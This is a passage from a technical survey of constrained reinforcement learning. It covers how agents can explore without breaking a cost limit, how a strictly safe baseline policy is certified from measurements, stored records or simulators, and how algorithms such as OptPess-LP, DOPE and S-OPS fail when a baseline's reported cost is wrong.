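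The factor is probably avoidable. EpsMix and StepMix always fall back on the original baseline, even if the agent has since certified a better policy. The search by Zuo and Stradi for a baseline with more slack would help, because a policy with more slack also earns more. In the one-step example, the search would find a policy that earns at least 0.67, halfway from the floor to the best policy's reward. The agent could then run an untested policy in one episode in five instead of one in ten. The number of episodes the search needs grows as $1/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$, as in the lower bound, but with higher powers of $H$ and $S$.

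### Tests on random problems

Li and colleagues tested StepMix and EpsMix on a randomly generated problem with 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps, averaging over 10 trials. The baseline chose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's true long-run value. Both algorithms stayed above the floor in every setting and converged to the best policy, with EpsMix converging slightly faster. BPI-UCBVI, which has no constraint, also converged but fell below the floor in early episodes. A higher floor delayed convergence, and a better baseline improved performance throughout.

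They then compared StepMix and EpsMix with DOPE and OptPess-LP on a problem with 4 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, using lost reward as the cost. None of the four broke the constraint. DOPE left the baseline first but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, which suggests that it explored less efficiently. OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

These baselines are unusually informative because they take every action with positive probability, so the agent learns something about every choice before it departs from the baseline. A fixed rule written by an engineer would not provide this data. In the second test, an action whose value is 0.5 below the best one still gets about a twelfth of the best action's probability. Li and colleagues also ran both algorithms with a baseline learned from stored data, and performance hardly changed.

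### Other ways to protect each episode

For one-step problems with rewards linear in the action's features, *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) had already set a floor on the reward of every action. Choosing randomly between a safe and an unsafe action doesn't satisfy this floor, because it applies to whichever action is chosen. If actions can be blended, as with the dose of a drug, the agent can instead mix a small amount of a new action into the baseline. When the baseline earns 0.6 and no reward is negative, an action that is 90% baseline and 10% new earns at least 0.54.

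*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends the rule to a network of agents that choose one action together and each observe their own reward. The floor applies to the network's average reward, so a single agent's reward can fall below it. With two clinics and a baseline that earns 0.6 at both, an action that earns 1.0 at one and 0.1 at the other averages 0.55 and passes.

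*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper, gives each episode an exploration budget, which limits how far the agent's performance may fall below that of a conservative policy. The agent re-estimates this conservative policy from all the data so far. It follows an optimistic policy but overrides it to stay within the budget. The algorithm also decides when in an episode to explore, because an agent that always explored from the first step might use up the budget early and learn little about later states. On simulated sepsis and HIV treatment tasks, the algorithm learned while performing well compared with the baseline for every patient.

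The algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues works when there are too many states to list, and it already enforces a lower limit on an expected total "utility". Setting the utility equal to the reward gives the constraint of this section. Their regret bound still multiplies $\sqrt K$ by a factor that contains $1/\kappa$, because it doesn't use the agreement between reward and safety.

### Judging a new policy from old episodes

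All of these methods for longer episodes rely on a model of the environment or a way to generalise between states. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) presents COPTIMIST, an algorithm that avoids the model. It enforces the constraint on total reward, not a floor for each episode, by using off-policy evaluation to estimate the value of one policy from data that other policies gathered.

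Suppose the agent has run $n$ episodes with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$. Let $x_j$ be the sequence of states and actions in episode $j$, $R_j$ its total reward, and $q(x\mid\pi)$ the probability of sequence $x$ under policy $\pi$. The estimate for a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min\Big\{C,\ \frac{q(x_j\mid\pi)}{\frac1n\sum_i q(x_j\mid\pi_i)}\Big\}\,R_j .$$

An episode gets more weight if the new policy is more likely to produce it than the old ones were. The transition probabilities cancel in this weight, so the agent can compute it without knowing them. For example, if the old policies took an action with probability 0.2 and the new one takes it with probability 0.8, a one-step episode with that action gets a weight of 4. Over ten such steps the weight could reach about a million, so the formula caps it at $C$.

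Another remedy is to draw the policy's parameters at random before each episode and learn the distribution they come from. The weights then depend only on the parameters' probabilities, so they don't multiply from step to step.

In each episode, COPTIMIST picks the policy whose estimate plus confidence width is highest. It then applies a budget test like that of Garcelon and colleagues, using lower bounds from these estimates, and runs the baseline if the policy fails the test. Daoudi and colleagues prove that the constraint holds throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the most favourable case, regret grows as $\sqrt K$ plus a term of order $\Delta_0/\big(\alpha V_0(\alpha V_0+\Delta_0)\big)$. The proof requires the policies to overlap enough in what they do, because reweighting cannot estimate the outcome of something the agent has never tried.

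Daoudi and colleagues first tested COPTIMIST on a 3-by-4 grid with 10 steps and $\alpha=0.1$. Neither it nor the tabular, model-based algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues broke the constraint, and the tabular algorithm had lower regret. COPTIMIST also learned to drive a car up a hill, a task with continuous position and speed that the tabular algorithm can't handle. With a baseline reward of 17 and $\alpha=0.5$, COPTIMIST never broke the constraint and did almost as well as its unconstrained version, which did break it for a while. But Daoudi and colleagues capped the confidence widths at 20 because the widths from the theory can make the agent too pessimistic, and the proof doesn't cover the capped version.

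For neural-network policies, fitted Q-evaluation replaces reweighting. It trains a network on stored data to predict a given policy's future reward, and repeating this on random subsets of the data gives an estimate of the uncertainty. On a pole-balancing task, the conservative agent stayed close to the baseline at first and later reached the maximum reward, while the ordinary agent fell far short of the constraint early on. On two simulated robots, Cheetah and Hopper, with $\alpha=0.2$, the conservative agent met the constraint most of the time. These tests used three runs each.

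Fully meeting the constraint on the robots required a stricter test than the constraint itself, because the networks overestimate rewards even when the agent tries to be pessimistic. For example, halving the allowed loss would make the agent aim for 90% of the baseline's total reward to achieve 80%. The baseline's data also helped the robots learn faster. Daoudi and colleagues attribute this to the baselines, which were both safe and informative because they came from partly trained agents.

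## Where a strictly safe baseline comes from

Zero-violation algorithms start from a policy whose expected cost is already known to be below the limit. Occasionally this is known without testing, as when the policy leaves a machine idle and so harms nobody. Usually someone has to gather evidence by running an existing policy and measuring it, analysing old records, modelling the part of the environment that matters for safety, or training in a simulator. If none of these is possible, the agent has to break the limit for a while to learn a safe policy.

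### Measuring a policy already in use

Many operators already have a policy in service, and running it for longer adds no new kind of risk. Its average cost over $n$ episodes estimates its expected cost. If an episode can cost anything from 0 to $H$, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true cost exceeds the average by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2/H^2}$. To bring this probability down to $\delta$, the operator needs

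$$n=\frac{H^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. With $H=10$ and 99% confidence, it takes about 920 episodes to show that the cost is at most 0.5 above the average. (Bounding the error in both directions takes about 1,060.) An error of 0.05 takes a hundred times as many, or about 92,000.

The smaller the slack, the more precise the operator's estimate needs to be. If the limit is 5 and the measured average is 4, 920 episodes are enough to certify a slack of 0.5. If the average is 4.9, that many episodes can't certify any slack, and the operator needs about 92,000 to certify a slack of 0.05.

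Liu and colleagues give a rule for an agent that doesn't know the slack in advance. The agent runs the baseline until the gap between the limit and the average cost is at least three times the confidence width $w$, then uses the average plus $w$ as its upper bound on the baseline's cost. The certified slack is then at least $2w$. When the gap is exactly $3w$, the true slack is at most $4w$, so the certified slack is at least half the true slack.

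The rule is sound, but their width is too small. For $k$ baseline episodes they use the first formula below, while Hoeffding's inequality for a total between 0 and $H$ gives the second:

$$w=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{kH}},\qquad w=H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

The first formula would suit the average cost of a single step if all $kH$ steps were independent. But the cost of an episode is $H$ times that average, and the steps within an episode are usually not independent. Suppose a policy's cost is 10 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest. After $k$ episodes, its average cost per episode has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt k$, but for $K=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$ the first formula gives a width of only $1.2/\sqrt k$. The error exceeds this width about four times in five.

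The correct width requires $H^3/2$ times as many episodes, which is 500 times as many when $H$ is 10. With a slack of 1, the agent needs up to 11,600 baseline episodes instead of 24. DOPE's opening phase is still much longer, at about 5 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that an unknown baseline cost does not change the order of the regret therefore still holds.

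When accidents are rare, fewer episodes are enough to certify the slack. In the earlier crash example, where the limit on the crash probability is 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires 92,000 episodes to estimate that probability to within 0.005. But a policy that crashes in 0.5% of episodes has only a 1% chance of completing 920 episodes without a crash, so 920 crash-free episodes certify a slack of 0.005 at 99% confidence.

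### Records of past episodes

A policy can be certified from stored data before it is ever run. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) computes a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected return from episodes that other policies produced. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same researchers, uses this bound to search for better policies. The user picks a performance floor and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most $\delta$.

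If cost is counted as negative reward, this algorithm can produce strictly safe baselines. With a cost limit of 5 and a reward floor of −4, any policy it returns has a cost of at most 4, and so a slack of at least 1, except with probability at most $\delta$. It may return no policy if there is too little data.

The method reweights old episodes, as COPTIMIST does, so the data must also overlap with the new policy.

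The probability of ever accepting a bad policy is at most $k\delta$ over $k$ rounds of the search. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated a bound of $2\delta$ for any number of rounds, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At $\delta=0.05$, the bound for ten rounds is therefore 50% instead of 10%. An operator who wants a 5% bound over ten rounds has to run each round at 0.5%.

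Safe policy improvement is a related approach with a floor set by the old policy itself. Given records that a policy $\pi_B$ produced, the task is to compute a new policy $\pi_I$ with

$$\mathbb P\big(V_r^{\pi_I}\ge V_r^{\pi_B}-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a tolerance. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, copy the old policy wherever the data are too thin. Suppose the old policy takes actions A, B and C in some state with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the records contain plenty of data on A and B but little on C. The new policy keeps C at 0.1 and gives the other 0.9 to whichever of A and B looks better.

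Changing the old policy only where there are enough visits needs much less coverage than reweighting a whole new policy, because the records don't have to cover what the best policy does. With almost no data, the method returns the old policy nearly unchanged. The required number of visits per state-action pair rises as the tolerance shrinks.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the data needed by using known links between transition probabilities. For instance, if a robot is equally likely to slip on every icy tile, 50 visits to each of 20 tiles give 1,000 samples for estimating one slip probability, rather than 50 samples for each tile's own probability.

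The guarantee is relative to the old policy and contains no cost limit, so a new policy learned from the records of a reckless one may be nearly as reckless. It gives a strictly safe baseline only if the old policy had slack. For example, if cost is treated as negative reward, the old policy has a cost of 3, and the tolerance is 0.5, then the new policy has a cost of at most 3.5. Under a limit of 5, that leaves a slack of at least 1.5. The new policy may have much more slack than that, and learning it requires no new episodes.

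### When nobody wrote the policy down

The records often come from people, and nobody can state the policy they followed. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, mention dialogue systems, drug trials and crop management. They estimate the old policy from the records and use the estimate in its place. They prove that the resulting policy is still a safe improvement on the true old policy, and in their experiments it performed only slightly worse than when they used the true old policy.

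Li and colleagues use such records to obtain a baseline for exploration. Their agent starts with no baseline, only episodes from an unknown policy $\mu$ that earns more than the reward floor $F$. It first runs VI-LCB, an offline algorithm that plans with pessimistic values. Actions with little data get low estimates, so the plan stays close to what the records support. StepMix then uses the resulting policy as its baseline.

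Let $\bar\kappa=(V_r^{\mu}-F)/2$, which is half of the margin that $\mu$ had above the floor. With about

$$\frac{H^5SA}{\bar\kappa^2}$$

stored episodes, up to constants and logarithms, StepMix keeps both its safety guarantee and its order of regret. The offline step may lose half of the margin, and the other half serves as the tolerated loss while the agent explores. For 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, with $\mu$ earning 6 and a floor of 5.4, the formula gives about 56 million episodes. A hospital or a shop is unlikely to have that many.

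Li and colleagues needed far fewer episodes in their experiments. They used a problem with 5 states, 5 actions, 3 steps and a floor of 2.2. No policy can earn more than 3 in this problem, so $\bar\kappa$ is at most 0.4 and the formula gives at least 38,000 episodes. They collected 5,000 episodes from one policy and 8,000 from another, and both baselines were good enough. Like the baselines in their other tests, these policies tried every action, so the data covered every choice to some extent.

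### Knowing the part that matters for safety

Some environments are complicated only in ways that don't affect safety. Suppose a taxi must not run out of fuel. The risk depends on its location and fuel level, but not on where its passenger is waiting or wants to go. With 25 locations, 10 fuel levels and 20 combinations of pick-up point and destination, there are 5,000 states, but only the 250 combinations of location and fuel level matter for safety.

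*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) reduces the environment to a small model by mapping each state to a simpler one. This mapping must preserve expected cost, so that a policy defined on the simple states has the same expected cost in the small model as in the full environment. If engineers can supply the small model with its transition probabilities, the agent can use linear programming to find a safe policy before its first episode. It can also find the policy with the lowest expected cost, which gives the baseline the largest slack the environment permits.

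The safe policy on the simple states may earn little reward because it ignores the passenger, so it could drive around without ever picking anyone up. A policy that uses the full state can be optimal, but Simão, Jansen and Spaan note that it has no safety guarantee of its own. Their algorithm starts with the conservative policy and moves to the greedy one during training. They prove that it stays safe under their assumptions, and it did so in their experiments even when reward and safety conflicted.

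The method relies heavily on someone correctly identifying which variables affect safety. If a taxi burns noticeably more fuel with a passenger than without one, the small model should include the passenger too.

### Simulators and related tasks

With a simulator, engineers can train a cautious policy and measure its cost as often as they like, and no violation does any harm. The open question is how much of the measured slack remains in the real environment. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, give a bound. They study problems without a fixed length, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later costs. If two environments differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every reward, cost and transition distribution and in where episodes start, a policy's expected cost differs between them by at most

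$$\varepsilon L,\qquad L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 190 and the total cost is at most 10. A simulator error of 0.001 can then put the cost estimate off by 0.19, and an error of 0.01 can put it off by 1.9. The effect is this large because errors add up over the steps of an episode.

Nobody knows the friction of a real floor exactly, so Ni and Kamgarpour train on a family of simulated tasks, which might differ in friction or joint stiffness. They require one policy that is safe in all of them. The real task is a new member of the family, and the agent doesn't know which.

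1. Draw a large number of tasks at random from the family.
2. Keep a subset in which any two tasks are at least $\varepsilon$ apart. If the subset may still miss too much of the family, double the number of tasks and start again.
3. For each task in the subset, learn a nearly optimal policy and record its expected reward and cost.
4. Learn one policy $\pi_s$ that is safe in every task of the subset. One way to do this is to keep improving the policy on whichever task it violates most.

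Step 4 can succeed only if such a policy exists. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that a single policy has a slack of at least $\xi$ in every task of the family. A family of driving tasks that includes both left-hand and right-hand traffic would violate this assumption, unless the car is allowed to stay parked.

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the theorem to apply, $\pi_s$ keeps more than seven eighths of $\xi$ in the real task. That is ample slack, but guaranteeing it takes many tasks. The guarantee fails with probability $25\delta+9\delta\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of tasks needed to cover nearly the whole family. With $C=100$ and $\delta=0.001$, the guarantee holds with about 93% probability, and step 1 starts with 48 million simulated tasks.

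In the real task, the agent first runs $\pi_s$ and then mixes in the stored policy with the highest recorded reward. Before each episode, it picks one of the two at random, as in S-OPS. The probability of picking the stored policy starts small, at about 0.04 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=1$. If the average reward or cost strays too far from the recorded values, the agent concludes that the stored policy belongs to a different task, discards it and tries the next one. Otherwise it raises the probability. The agent's confidence width is proportional to the largest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

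The agent thus only has to identify its task among the stored ones. This takes a number of samples proportional to $C$, up to logarithms, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound. According to their comparison, a safe agent without training needs a number proportional to $S^2A/(1-\gamma)$, with the other factors unchanged.

Whether $C$ is smaller than the factor without training depends on how many unknown parameters the family has. With 49 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\xi=1$ and a target error of 0.1 in reward, the factor without training is about 96,000. If the tasks differ in one parameter with a standard deviation of 0.1, $C$ is about 3,000, so training reduces the factor about 30-fold. With two such parameters, $C$ is about 14 million, so training gives no reduction. In either case, the family supplies the baseline $\pi_s$, which may be the more valuable result.

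Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid, with tasks drawn from a truncated normal distribution. It stayed safe and learned faster than DOPE+ and the other safe methods they tried.

### Learning a baseline by breaking the limit for a while

An agent can't be safe from the first episode if it has no policy in service, no records and no model. Some algorithms instead keep the total violation bounded, no matter how long learning lasts. They differ in how they count violations and in what information the agent needs.

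OptPess-PrimalDual needs only a cost $c_0$, below the limit, that some policy attains, and it keeps the signed total violation below a constant. It estimates costs optimistically, so it tries untested actions early, and its safety margin shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithms. In the proof by Liu and colleagues, errors in the cost estimates add up to at most about $8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, up to logarithms, while the margins add up to about $10H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$. Caution in later episodes therefore more than offsets the errors.

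The constant is so large that, with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a slack of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the formula brings the margin down to half the slack only after about 200 billion episodes. Until then, the bound does not rule out the agent exceeding the limit in every episode.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) bounds the positive-part total instead. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, also tightens the limit by a shrinking margin, but the margin has to cover the error in each episode separately. The margin shrinks as $k^{-1/6}$ in episode $k$, no faster than the error. After a certain point the margin is larger than the error, and every later episode stays within the limit. The positive-part total therefore grows at most logarithmically. FlexDOME also penalises abrupt policy changes to keep the policy from swinging back and forth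 across the limit.

A margin that shrinks so slowly lowers the reward in every episode. Regret over $K$ episodes grows as $K^{5/6}$, which is 100,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt K$. The agent must also be given the slack of some safe policy, but not the policy itself.

In simulations with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, averaged over five runs, FlexDOME's violations stayed close to zero while those of two competing methods kept growing. Zuo, Wang and He multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ for these runs. Without that scaling, even with an unspecified constant in the theorem set to 1, the margin would be more than any policy could earn in an episode until about 40 million episodes, so no policy could meet the tightened limit before then. The simulations therefore support the idea of a shrinking margin, but they don't test the margin used in the theorem.

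CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, is the most direct answer because it produces a strictly safe baseline, assuming only that a strictly safe policy exists. Its first phase ignores reward. One learning algorithm picks policies that reduce violation, and a second shifts weight to whichever constraint those policies violate most. The phase ends when the observed costs are too far below the limits for learning errors or luck to explain the gap.

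The new baseline is a random draw from all the policies of the first phase, including the bad ones. In the running example, if the agent has played A 900 times and B 100 times, the draw has an average cost of 0.33 and a slack of 0.17, although B alone is unsafe. Stradi and colleagues prove that the slack the agent can certify is at least half of the Slater margin $\rho$. The agent then runs S-OPS with this baseline, and with high probability it never exceeds the limit again. All violations then fall in the first phase, so the sum of their positive parts is a constant.

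The proven bound on the length of that phase is of order $(C_P/\rho)^4$ episodes, where $C_P$ measures how slowly the first learning algorithm improves. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, $C_P$ is about 2,200, ignoring constants and logarithms, and for $\rho=1$ the bound is above $10^{13}$ episodes. Stradi and colleagues point out that the fourth power becomes a square if the algorithm's regret has no logarithmic factor, which would reduce the bound to about 5 million episodes.

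| Algorithm | What the agent must know | Total violation | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | a cost below the limit that some policy attains | constant, signed total | $\sqrt K/(\tau-c_0)$ |
| FlexDOME | the slack of some safe policy | logarithmic, positive-part total | $K^{5/6}$ |
| CV-OPS | that a strictly safe policy exists | constant, positive-part total | $\sqrt K/\min\{\rho,\rho^2\}$ |

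CV-OPS needs the least knowledge and has the strongest bound on violation. Its regret bound predates the 2026 analysis of S-OPS, which should allow $\min\{\rho,\rho^2\}$ in that bound to be replaced with $\rho$. FlexDOME has the advantage that its current policy approaches the best one, whereas the other two bounds concern totals over all episodes.

The two phases of CV-OPS can take place in different settings. An operator could run the first phase on a test track with the same dynamics as the road, where a violation does little harm, and then use the resulting baseline to start the second phase on the road. If the operator already has a baseline with a little slack, MA-OPS can search for a better one without any violation.

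## What fails when the baseline is not what it was thought to be

Proofs of zero violation take the baseline's cost as given. The probability $1-\delta$ accounts for the chance that the agent's samples are misleading, but not for the chance that an engineer or a simulator supplied the wrong cost. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and there is a 5% chance that the supplied cost is wrong, zero violation is guaranteed only with a probability of about 90%.

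Liu and colleagues, Bura and colleagues and Stradi and colleagues assume that the baseline's reported cost is correct and don't analyse errors in it, but the consequences of an error follow from the rules of their algorithms. Here $c$ is the baseline's reported cost, $c^*$ is its true cost and $d=\tau-c$ is the reported slack. The table shows the consequences in the running example, where the limit $\tau$ is 0.5, B costs 0.6 and A is the baseline with a reported cost of 0.3.

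| True cost of A | OptPess-LP | DOPE | S-OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | safe, larger regret bound | safe, opening phase longer than necessary | safe, fewer trials of B |
| 0.38 | safe, leaves the baseline late | safe, opening phase too short | no guarantee |
| 0.45 | safe, never leaves the baseline | safe, opening phase far too short | exceeds the limit after a while |
| 0.55 | unsafe in every episode | unsafe throughout the opening phase | unsafe from the first episode |

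### A reported cost that is too high

If A costs 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.3, every safety proof still holds, because the proofs need only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, as Liu and colleagues and Zuo and Stradi both say. The agent earns less reward, however, because it assumes a slack of 0.2 when the true slack is 0.3. S-OPS at first runs an untested candidate in 29% of episodes instead of 38%, and DOPE's opening phase is 2.25 times as long as it would be with the true cost.

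OptPess-LP stops using the baseline sooner when the reported cost is higher. It switches once the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between the reported cost and the limit, and the higher reported cost raises that midpoint from 0.35 to 0.40. However, this also reduces the margin for untried choices from 0.15 to 0.10.

### A reported cost that is too low, with a safe baseline

Suppose A costs 0.45. OptPess-LP stops playing A only when its pessimistic estimate of A's cost is below 0.40, and on the good event that estimate is never below the true cost. The agent therefore plays A forever, which is safe but gives linear regret. This happens whenever the true slack is no more than half the reported slack.

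If A's cost is 0.38, the agent still leaves A, but its estimate must be within 0.02 of the truth instead of 0.10, which takes about 25 times as much data. The reward bonus is also too small, because the agent divides by the reported slack rather than the smaller true slack. OptPess-LP's bonus is twice what the mixing argument needs, so it is still large enough whenever the true slack is at least half the reported one. DOPE's bonus has almost no such margin, so an agent using DOPE may overlook a good action that it has rarely tried.

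DOPE remains safe for a different reason. After the opening phase, it checks policies using pessimistic costs computed from its own data, not the reported cost. But the length of the opening phase is proportional to $1/d^2$. If the true slack is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the phase is 16 times too short, and the linear program may have no solution when it ends. An operator can avoid this problem by continuing to run the baseline until a solution appears.

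### Why mixing breaks the limit

Mixing uses the reported cost in the safety argument itself. Take an agent that accepts the figure of 0.3 for A and never measures it. Once it knows that B costs 0.6, it plays B two thirds of the time and believes that the expected cost is 0.5. If A really costs 0.45, the expected cost is

$$\tfrac13\times0.45+\tfrac23\times0.6=0.55,$$

and the agent exceeds the limit in every episode from then on.

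S-OPS does somewhat better because it also estimates A's cost from data when it updates its candidate policy. If it draws the baseline with probability $\lambda$ and the candidate's pessimistic cost is $w$, the true expected cost of the draw is at most

$$\lambda c^*+(1-\lambda)w=\tau+\lambda\,(c^*-c).$$

The excess is therefore at most the error in the report times the probability of drawing the baseline. Zuo and Stradi's bound on the sum of these probabilities holds even if the report is wrong, so the total violation grows at most as $\sqrt K/d$, which is the same rate in $K$ as for algorithms that don't guarantee safety.

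In a run of 100,000 episodes with accurate averages and a candidate that starts out always playing B, the draw stays within the limit for about 2,300 episodes because the agent's pessimism about B makes up for its error about A. The expected cost then rises to a peak of 0.525 and slowly falls, but it is still about 0.01 over the limit at the end of the run. Learning more about B makes the agent less safe for a while, contrary to what an operator would expect.

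MA-OPS, which searches for a baseline with more slack, can remove the agent's reliance on a wrong reported cost. If the search ends with a new baseline, the agent bounds that policy's cost using its own data. But the agent keeps the old baseline if the reported slack is at least half of its optimistic estimate of the Slater margin, and a reported cost that is too low makes this more likely. The draws during the search also rely on the reported cost.

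### A baseline that breaks the limit

If the baseline's true cost is above the limit, OptPess-LP runs the baseline in every episode, because its test can never pass on the good event. The rule of running the baseline until the test passes was meant to be cautious, but here it produces the worst outcome in the table.

OptPess-LP can keep playing an unsafe baseline even after collecting enough data to find a safe policy. Suppose the baseline chooses with equal probability between action A, whose true cost is 0.3, and another action, whose cost is 0.8. Its expected cost is 0.55, which is over the limit. After enough episodes, the data show that always playing A is safe, but OptPess-LP considers other policies only after the baseline has passed its safety check. DOPE has no such condition, so when its opening phase ends, its linear program finds the safe policy and the agent switches to it.

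That phase may be long. In the media-streaming problem it lasts roughly 551,000 episodes, and all of them would be unsafe if the baseline actually used the fast service more than 5 times on average. If the baseline always takes the same actions, the agent learns nothing about the alternatives, so DOPE may have no certified policy to switch to.

S-OPS stops drawing the baseline as soon as it certifies a candidate, without waiting for a phase to end. It can therefore stop using an unsafe baseline sooner than the other algorithms, although it is also the one that exceeds the limit when the baseline is slightly misreported.

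### What a check would add

In all of these cases the agent observes the cost of every baseline episode, but the algorithms never compare these costs with the reported cost. If the average over $n$ baseline episodes exceeds the reported cost by more than $H\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, the agent can conclude with confidence $1-\delta$ that the report is wrong. With a reported cost of 0.3 and a true cost of 0.45, about 410 plays of A are enough to detect the error with 99% probability, at a 1% risk of a false alarm. Checking after each of 100,000 episodes takes about twice as many plays, because the margin has to hold at every check.

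If the agent's own upper bound on the baseline's cost is below the limit, it can replace the reported figure with that bound and continue with less slack. If its lower bound is above the limit, it should stop running the baseline. It may then have no safe policy, and a person has to decide whether to halt the system.

Checking the baseline against data limits the damage but can't prevent it, since the agent has no data before the first episode. Small errors are also the hardest to detect. With one step per episode, detecting a baseline that exceeds the limit by 0.05 takes about 920 episodes at 99% confidence, by which point the total excess is 46. If it exceeds the limit by 0.005, detection takes about 92,000 episodes and the total excess is 460.

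### States that leave something out

The baseline may be as safe as reported even though the model of the environment is wrong. Suppose an episode has two steps, in which a car first drives at normal speed or fast and then brakes early or late for a bend. Driving fast heats the brakes, and braking late with hot brakes costs 1. Every other combination costs 0. The cost limit is 0.5, and the state includes the car's position but not its brake temperature.

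The agent has driven fast and braked early, and driven normally and braked late, always with a safety cost of 0. A tabular algorithm combines these data and estimates that driving fast and braking late also has a cost of 0, but its true cost is 1. If the agent has already had 1,000 safe late-braking episodes, it needs about 1,000 accidents before its average cost for late braking reaches 0.5, ignoring the allowances for error.

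More data of the earlier kind would make this worse, because the allowances for uncertainty would shrink around the wrong value. The error comes from combining choices made under different policies, which is how an agent certifies a policy it has never run. The baseline's measured cost is unaffected because the agent measures it by running the whole policy. An operator can rely on that figure even with a poor description of the states, as long as the hidden conditions start afresh in each episode.

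### A misjudged reward in conservative exploration

With a constraint on total reward, a mistake about the baseline's reward $V_0$ is less symmetrical than one might think. Let $n$ be the number of baseline episodes so far, and let $\sum\underline v$ add up the lower bounds on the reward of the other policies, including the one the agent is considering for episode $k$. The budget test can be rearranged as

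$$\sum\underline v\ \ge\ \big[(1-\alpha)k-n\big]\,V_0 .$$

If the bracket is positive, a larger $V_0$ makes the test stricter. If it is zero or negative, the constraint holds for any $V_0$ because rewards are never negative. Overestimating $V_0$ is therefore always safe, so an agent that is unsure of its value should use an upper bound.

If the baseline's reported value is too high, the agent may never be able to stop running the baseline. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 but is reported to earn 0.6, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the best policy earns 0.52. The agent then tries to average at least 0.54 per episode, so even the best policy seems to use up budget. It can run that policy in at most three episodes out of four and has to run the baseline, which it counts as earning 0.6, in the rest.

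Underestimating the baseline's reward is unsafe. If the true reward is 0.6 per episode but the reported value is 0.4, the agent protects only 0.36 per episode, which is 60% of the baseline's true reward instead of 90%. A learning algorithm that soon finds better policies may never fall that low, but the guarantee no longer rules out such a drop.

Overestimating the baseline can trap an algorithm that must meet a floor in every episode. If someone sets the floor at 0.54 because they believe the baseline earns 0.6, and it really earns 0.5, EpsMix can't certify the baseline. In a one-step problem it has no data on anything else either, so it runs the baseline forever, below the floor each time. The same overestimate is harmless under the constraint on total reward. OptPess-LP gets stuck in the same way when its baseline is unsafe.

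### Requiring safety under many models

One remedy is to design the baseline to allow for possible error. A robust constrained Markov decision process requires the policy to meet its constraints under every transition model in a set. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses a ball around a nominal model, in which the transition probabilities for each state, action and step can vary separately. The learner samples from a simulator of the nominal model, so it doesn't have to visit dangerous states in the real environment.

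This protection lowers the reward. In the two-step version of the running example, A leads to the hazardous state with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. If either probability may be 0.05 higher, the best robust policy plays B half of the time instead of two thirds and earns 0.7 instead of 0.8. If either may be 0.15 higher, it plays B one time in six and earns 0.5. When A's true probability is 0.45, the error that raised the mixing agent's expected cost to 0.55, the second policy stays within the cost limit but the first exceeds it, with an expected cost of 0.525. So the engineers still have to know how wrong their model could be.

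SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, hands control back to the baseline during an episode. It similarly requires the baseline to be safe for every model in an initial set, which may be all models within a stated distance of a simulator. If the real system lies outside that set, the handover can come too late. For instance, an agent that has used 4 of a limit of 10 and expects the baseline to add at most 5 will continue, but if the baseline adds 8, the total is 12.

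In simulated tests, three competing methods started from the same baselines as SOOPER, but none stayed within the limit on every task. A sound starting policy is therefore not enough to keep a learning algorithm within the limit if the algorithm departs from it carelessly.

Engineers often train policies on many randomly altered versions of a simulator, a method called domain randomisation. *SPiDR* (2025) reports that the resulting policies often violate safety constraints in practice. It adds a penalty to the cost wherever the altered simulators predict different next states, so the policy learns to avoid situations that are hard to predict. Its guarantee again depends on the assumed range of simulators.

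### Testing each new policy on the baseline's own data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) removes the assumption about the simulator. Its method, Dejavu, trains a candidate policy in simulation but bases the decision to deploy it only on episodes in which the current baseline ran in the real system.

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline, and freeze it.
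2. Reweight the baseline's production episodes to estimate the candidate's cost. The weight at each step is the product, over all steps so far, of the candidate's probability of the chosen action divided by the baseline's.
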